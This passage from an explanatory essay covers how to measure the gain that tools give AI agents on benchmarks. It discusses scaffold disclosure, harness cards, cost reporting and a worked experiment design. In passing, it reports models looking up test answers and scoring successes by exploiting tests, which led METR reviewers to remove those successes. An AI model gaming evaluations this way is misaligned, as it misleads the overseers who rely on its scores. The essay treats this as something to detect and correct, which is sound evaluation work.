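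Moghadasi and Ghaderi attribute part of the gap to the scaffold field, which applies only to agents. But the agent papers scored higher on that field than their overall mean, which would fall to 0.36 without it.

The audit covers papers that introduce benchmarks, and later papers about agents may disclose more. For example, SWE-agent's paper gives the cost of a solved task. Even a full score on the audit would not be enough to interpret a tool gain, because the fields describe one way of running a model and a tool gain compares two.

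### What releases in 2026 report

Anthropic's test of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 is a fairly good example of disclosure. The web page *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that the model scored 56.8% on the expert-level test of that name by reasoning alone and 64.7% with web search, page retrieval and code execution. The scaffold condensed the history every 50,000 tokens, up to a total of 3 million. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the test, had Claude Opus 4.6 read every transcript for signs that the model had looked up an answer, and counted confirmed cases as wrong.

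If Anthropic ran all 2,500 questions, chance alone would move the 7.9-point gain by less than three points either way. The cause of the gain is less clear, because the set-up lists a token limit only for the run with tools. The scaffold also condenses the history, which could help a model reasoning at length without tools too.

Marking looked-up answers as wrong also overcorrects, since the model would have answered some of those questions correctly without the lookup. If reviewers confirmed lookups on 2% of the questions and the model could have solved 65% of these on its own, the penalty would lower the tool arm's score by 1.3 points too much. Rerunning those questions with the pages containing the answers blocked avoids this error.

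In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi gives three scores for Claude Fable 5, released in June, on GDP.pdf, a set of 100 prompts about real documents. The model scored 29.8% on the strict pass rate, 72.7% with an internal scaffold and 87.6% with Python tools. If all three figures use the same pass criterion and the Python runs used the internal scaffold, the scaffold added 43 points and Python added 15. Someone who saw only the first and last scores might credit Python with all 58 points.

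OpenAI's September announcement of its model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports in its opening lines a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports results under two scaffolds in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard scaffold carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The other, called the "provider adapter", preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

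| Reasoning effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard scaffold | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

The adapter added 36 points at maximum effort and 60 at medium effort. It also cost less than the standard scaffold at every effort level, so extra spending can't explain the difference. Extra effort raised the score by 24 points under the standard scaffold and made almost no difference under the adapter. Readers can see these patterns because ARC Prize published both sets of scores with their costs, rather than the 99.9% score alone.

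Publishing costs is practical. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists an average of $26.54 and 44 minutes per task for that model on the firm's own tests. It also gives the number of tokens read (28.3 billion) and written (275 million), so readers can compare budgets by cost or by tokens.

### Cards, checklists and run logs

Several groups have proposed standard forms for this information. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang and colleagues ask every benchmark submission to include a Harness Card covering seven layers of the scaffold:

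- execution: the runtime environment, step limits and budgets
- tools: the list of tools, their descriptions and how they report errors
- context: how much history the model sees, and how the scaffold shortens or retrieves it
- scheduling: the main loop and the rules for retrying
- observability: which records the scaffold keeps
- verification: self-checks and the detection of errors
- governance: permissions and points at which a person has to approve an action

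An evaluator measuring the gain from tools should fill in one card for each arm of the comparison. Any difference between the cards, other than the tools, could also explain the gain.

The reporting part of the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, by Zhu and colleagues, deals with the benchmark instead of the scaffold. Its 13 items cover whether developers release their data and evaluation code, guard against contamination, state which ability the benchmark measures, estimate the effect of flaws they can't remove, and report statistical significance and baselines. None of the ten benchmarks Zhu and colleagues assessed met every item, and for eight of them, the developers didn't acknowledge weaknesses in the design or implementation.

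People will leave gaps in a form they fill in by hand. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements in the 12 papers, and conclude that the evaluation software should write the record itself. They supply small additions to two agent scaffolds. After each run, these save a file with the versions, limits, token counts, cost, date and types of failure. The file format checks only that the entries have the right form, so a temperature of 999 would pass.

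Full run logs are more useful than any card, because a card records only what the evaluators believe they ran. Liu needed the published logs to discover the conversations that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had never graded. Liu argues that leaderboards should publish checks of their own software beside every score instead of relying on outsiders to find such errors. But public logs can leak test tasks into training data, so an evaluator with private tasks may have to restrict access to the logs.

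### Fixing, varying or tuning the scaffold

Evaluators who disclose their scaffold still have to choose which one to use. They can run every arm under one fixed scaffold, vary the scaffold systematically, or give each arm the scaffold that suits it best.

Using a fixed scaffold rules out differences in the software as a cause of differences in scores. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites METR, a research organisation that estimates the length of the tasks, in human working time, that an agent can complete at a given reliability. METR uses the same tasks, scoring and small set of scaffolds for every model in a batch. When it enlarged its task set and moved to new evaluation software, it announced the change and retested models.

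Zhang and colleagues accept fixed scaffolds as one valid method but object that any scaffold contains choices that suit some models better than others. The standard scaffold behind the Astra results, for example, discarded reasoning that the model could have used. An evaluator comparing a model with and without tools can run both arms on the same scaffold by emptying the tool list for one, but a scaffold designed around tool calls may work badly without them.

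The alternative that Zhang and colleagues propose is a grid of at least two models and two scaffolds, with the tasks, environment and stopping rules held constant. They recommend reporting how much scores vary with each factor, how often models swap places, and a coefficient for the interaction between model and scaffold:

$$\eta_p^2=\frac{SS_{\text{interaction}}}{SS_{\text{interaction}}+SS_{\text{error}}}$$

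SS stands for a sum of squares, and the error is the variation between repeated runs. Zhang and colleagues warn that small grids inflate this coefficient. It can also mislead because it leaves out the main effects. In their grid, the repeated runs were almost identical, so the coefficient is about 0.92 even though the interaction makes up only 9% of the total variation. For a tool gain, the difference in points between the gains under two scaffolds is easier to interpret.

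People who assess dangerous capabilities have good reasons to tune each system instead. If a test of hacking ability uses a weak scaffold or a small budget, a developer may release a model without the safeguards it needs, and attackers can build a better setup. In its playbook, OpenAI treats an avoidable underestimate as a measurement failure. It reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. In such cases, OpenAI says, evaluators should describe the score as a lower bound on the model's capability. It also recommends reporting the expected cost of a success, because an attack that rarely works may still be worth repeating if each attempt costs little.

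A high score doesn't show what produced it. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the scaffold with Astra's 99.9%. That doesn't follow from ARC Prize's results. They show that Astra needed the adapter to score so highly, but not that a weaker model could have done the same with it. Testing a second model under both scaffolds would help determine whether one could. Similarly, if an agent succeeds with tools after an evaluator has tuned it for months, the success may depend on the shell, the tokens, the retries or the prompt.

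Someone who only needs to know whether a system is dangerous can ignore where its capability comes from. But a company considering withholding a tool as a safeguard needs to know the best-attainable gain from that tool, which requires tuning the no-tool arm as much as the tool arm.

Evaluators can settle much of the dispute by stating which claim they are testing. OpenAI's playbook recommends the strongest credible set-up for claims about what a system can do, and shared conditions for claims about which system is better. Those shared conditions can include a fixed set of strong scaffolds chosen in advance, which seems the best compromise for measuring how much tools add. The playbook's suggestion of Codex CLI as a common scaffold needs more caution, because OpenAI makes Codex and it may suit OpenAI's models better than others.

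### A model experiment

The following design measures one model's tool gain separately from the effects of the prompt, the scaffold and the budget. It crosses three arms (plain, no-op tool and real tool) with two scaffolds and two budgets, giving 12 conditions.

1. Write down the main comparison and the smallest gain that would affect a decision before running anything.
2. Collect 250 new tasks that no model has trained on, plus a separate set for development. A model must be able to attempt them in text, with all the necessary material in the prompt. If a task consists of booking a flight, the plain arm scores zero by definition and there is nothing to measure.
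3. Write a separate prompt for each arm, and spend equal effort improving the plain and real-tool prompts on the development tasks. The no-op prompt should copy the real-tool prompt, and both should leave the tool optional and allow the model to reason in text.
4. Build a simple scaffold that only runs the model and its calls, and a full one that adds self-checks, summaries and retries. Every part that can work without tools should be active in all three arms.
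5. Set a small and a large budget in money, and tell the model its limit. Let the plain arm use its allowance for checking its work or for several answers with a realistic way of choosing one. Record tokens, time and tool use as well.
6. Seal the environment, run the conditions in random order on the same servers, and repeat any run that an outside fault interrupts.
7. Keep the grader out of the agent's reach. Before the main runs, test it on correct, faulty and empty answers. Afterwards, have experts who don't know the condition re-judge a sample of accepted and rejected runs from each arm.
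8. Publish the result of every task, the prompts, a card for each condition and, if the tasks can be public, the logs.

Suppose the experiment gives the following results for the invented example, in tasks solved per 100.

| Arm | Simple scaffold, small budget | Full scaffold, small budget | Simple scaffold, large budget | Full scaffold, large budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30 | 36 | 40 | 44 |
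| No-op tool | 26 | 30 | 35 | 38 |
| Real tool | 34 | 35 | 45 | 50 |

The familiar 20-point gain is the difference between the plain arm's score of 30 and the real-tool arm's score of 50. The other cells show what makes up that gain.

| Comparison | Effect it identifies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain arm, simple scaffold: large minus small budget | Extra budget without tools | +10 |
| Plain arm, large budget: full minus simple scaffold | Better scaffold without tools | +4 |
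| Full scaffold, large budget: no-op minus plain | Offering a tool that returns nothing | −6 |
| Full scaffold, large budget: real tool minus no-op | Working output, once the model has been offered a tool | +12 |
| Full scaffold, large budget: real tool minus plain | Equal-budget gain | +6 |
| Full scaffold: gain at large minus gain at small budget | Dependence of the gain on the budget | +7 |
| Large budget: gain under full minus gain under simple scaffold | Dependence of the gain on the scaffold | +1 |

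The first four effects add up to 20 points, though taking the steps in another order would divide that total differently. The main result is the equal-budget gain of six points. Half of the 12 points from working output only make up for the loss that the no-op tool caused, so the tool's contribution is not the full 12.

### How many runs it takes

Suppose the two arms get different results on a share q of the tasks and the true gain is g. To have an 80% chance of finding a gain that is significant at the usual 5% level, an evaluator needs about

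$$n = 7.84\,\frac{q-g^2}{g^2}$$

tasks, with one run per task in each arm. If q is 0.3, as in the invented example with 25 tasks gained and five lost, a 10-point gain needs about 230 tasks and a six-point gain about 650. The 250 tasks in the design are therefore enough for the larger gain but not for the one in the table.

Running every task once in all 12 conditions takes 3,000 runs. Repeating the tasks in the two conditions of the main comparison adds 500 runs and shows how much the results vary by chance. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues' grid took 1,800 runs. At the $26.54 per task that Artificial Analysis reports for Claude Fable 5.2, all 3,500 runs would cost about $93,000, but a cheaper model or shorter tasks would greatly reduce the cost.

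Differences between two gains are harder to measure. With 250 tasks, the margin of error on such a difference is about plus or minus nine points if the errors in the two gains are independent. The experiment would probably miss the seven-point change in the gain across budgets and would provide almost no evidence about the one-point change across scaffolds.

The expert review can be less precise than the runs. With error rates like those in the earlier invented audit, re-judging 50 accepted and 50 rejected runs from each of the two main conditions takes 200 judgements, and sampling alone leaves a margin of error of about nine points in the corrected gain. Doubling the sample reduces this to about seven. A review of this size can catch a badly biased grader but is too imprecise to correct a small gain, so it makes sense to put more effort into improving the grader beforehand. Such a review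 can still change the conclusion. According to OpenAI's playbook, METR's estimate of the task length GPT-5.4 could handle fell from about 13 hours to about six after human reviewers removed successes that came from exploiting the tests.

### What to drop when money is short

The no-op tool is the first thing to cut back, because it helps explain a gain but isn't needed to measure one. Keeping it only with the full scaffold and the large budget saves 750 runs. Dropping the simple scaffold as well leaves five conditions, or 1,750 runs with the repeats. These conditions still measure the equal-budget gain at both budgets, but no longer show how much that gain depends on the scaffold.

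The smallest useful comparison tests the model with and without the real tool, using the same scaffold and the budget that users will have. It takes 500 runs. Evaluators can then use the logs to calculate lower bounds for the scores at smaller budgets.

Reducing the number of tasks to keep all 12 conditions would be a mistake. With 40 tasks the experiment would take only 480 runs, but each gain would have a margin of error of about ±17 points, which is too wide to detect most of the effects in the table. Every version should keep the sealed environment and the test of the grader on empty answers, since they take little effort and extra runs cannot replace them.
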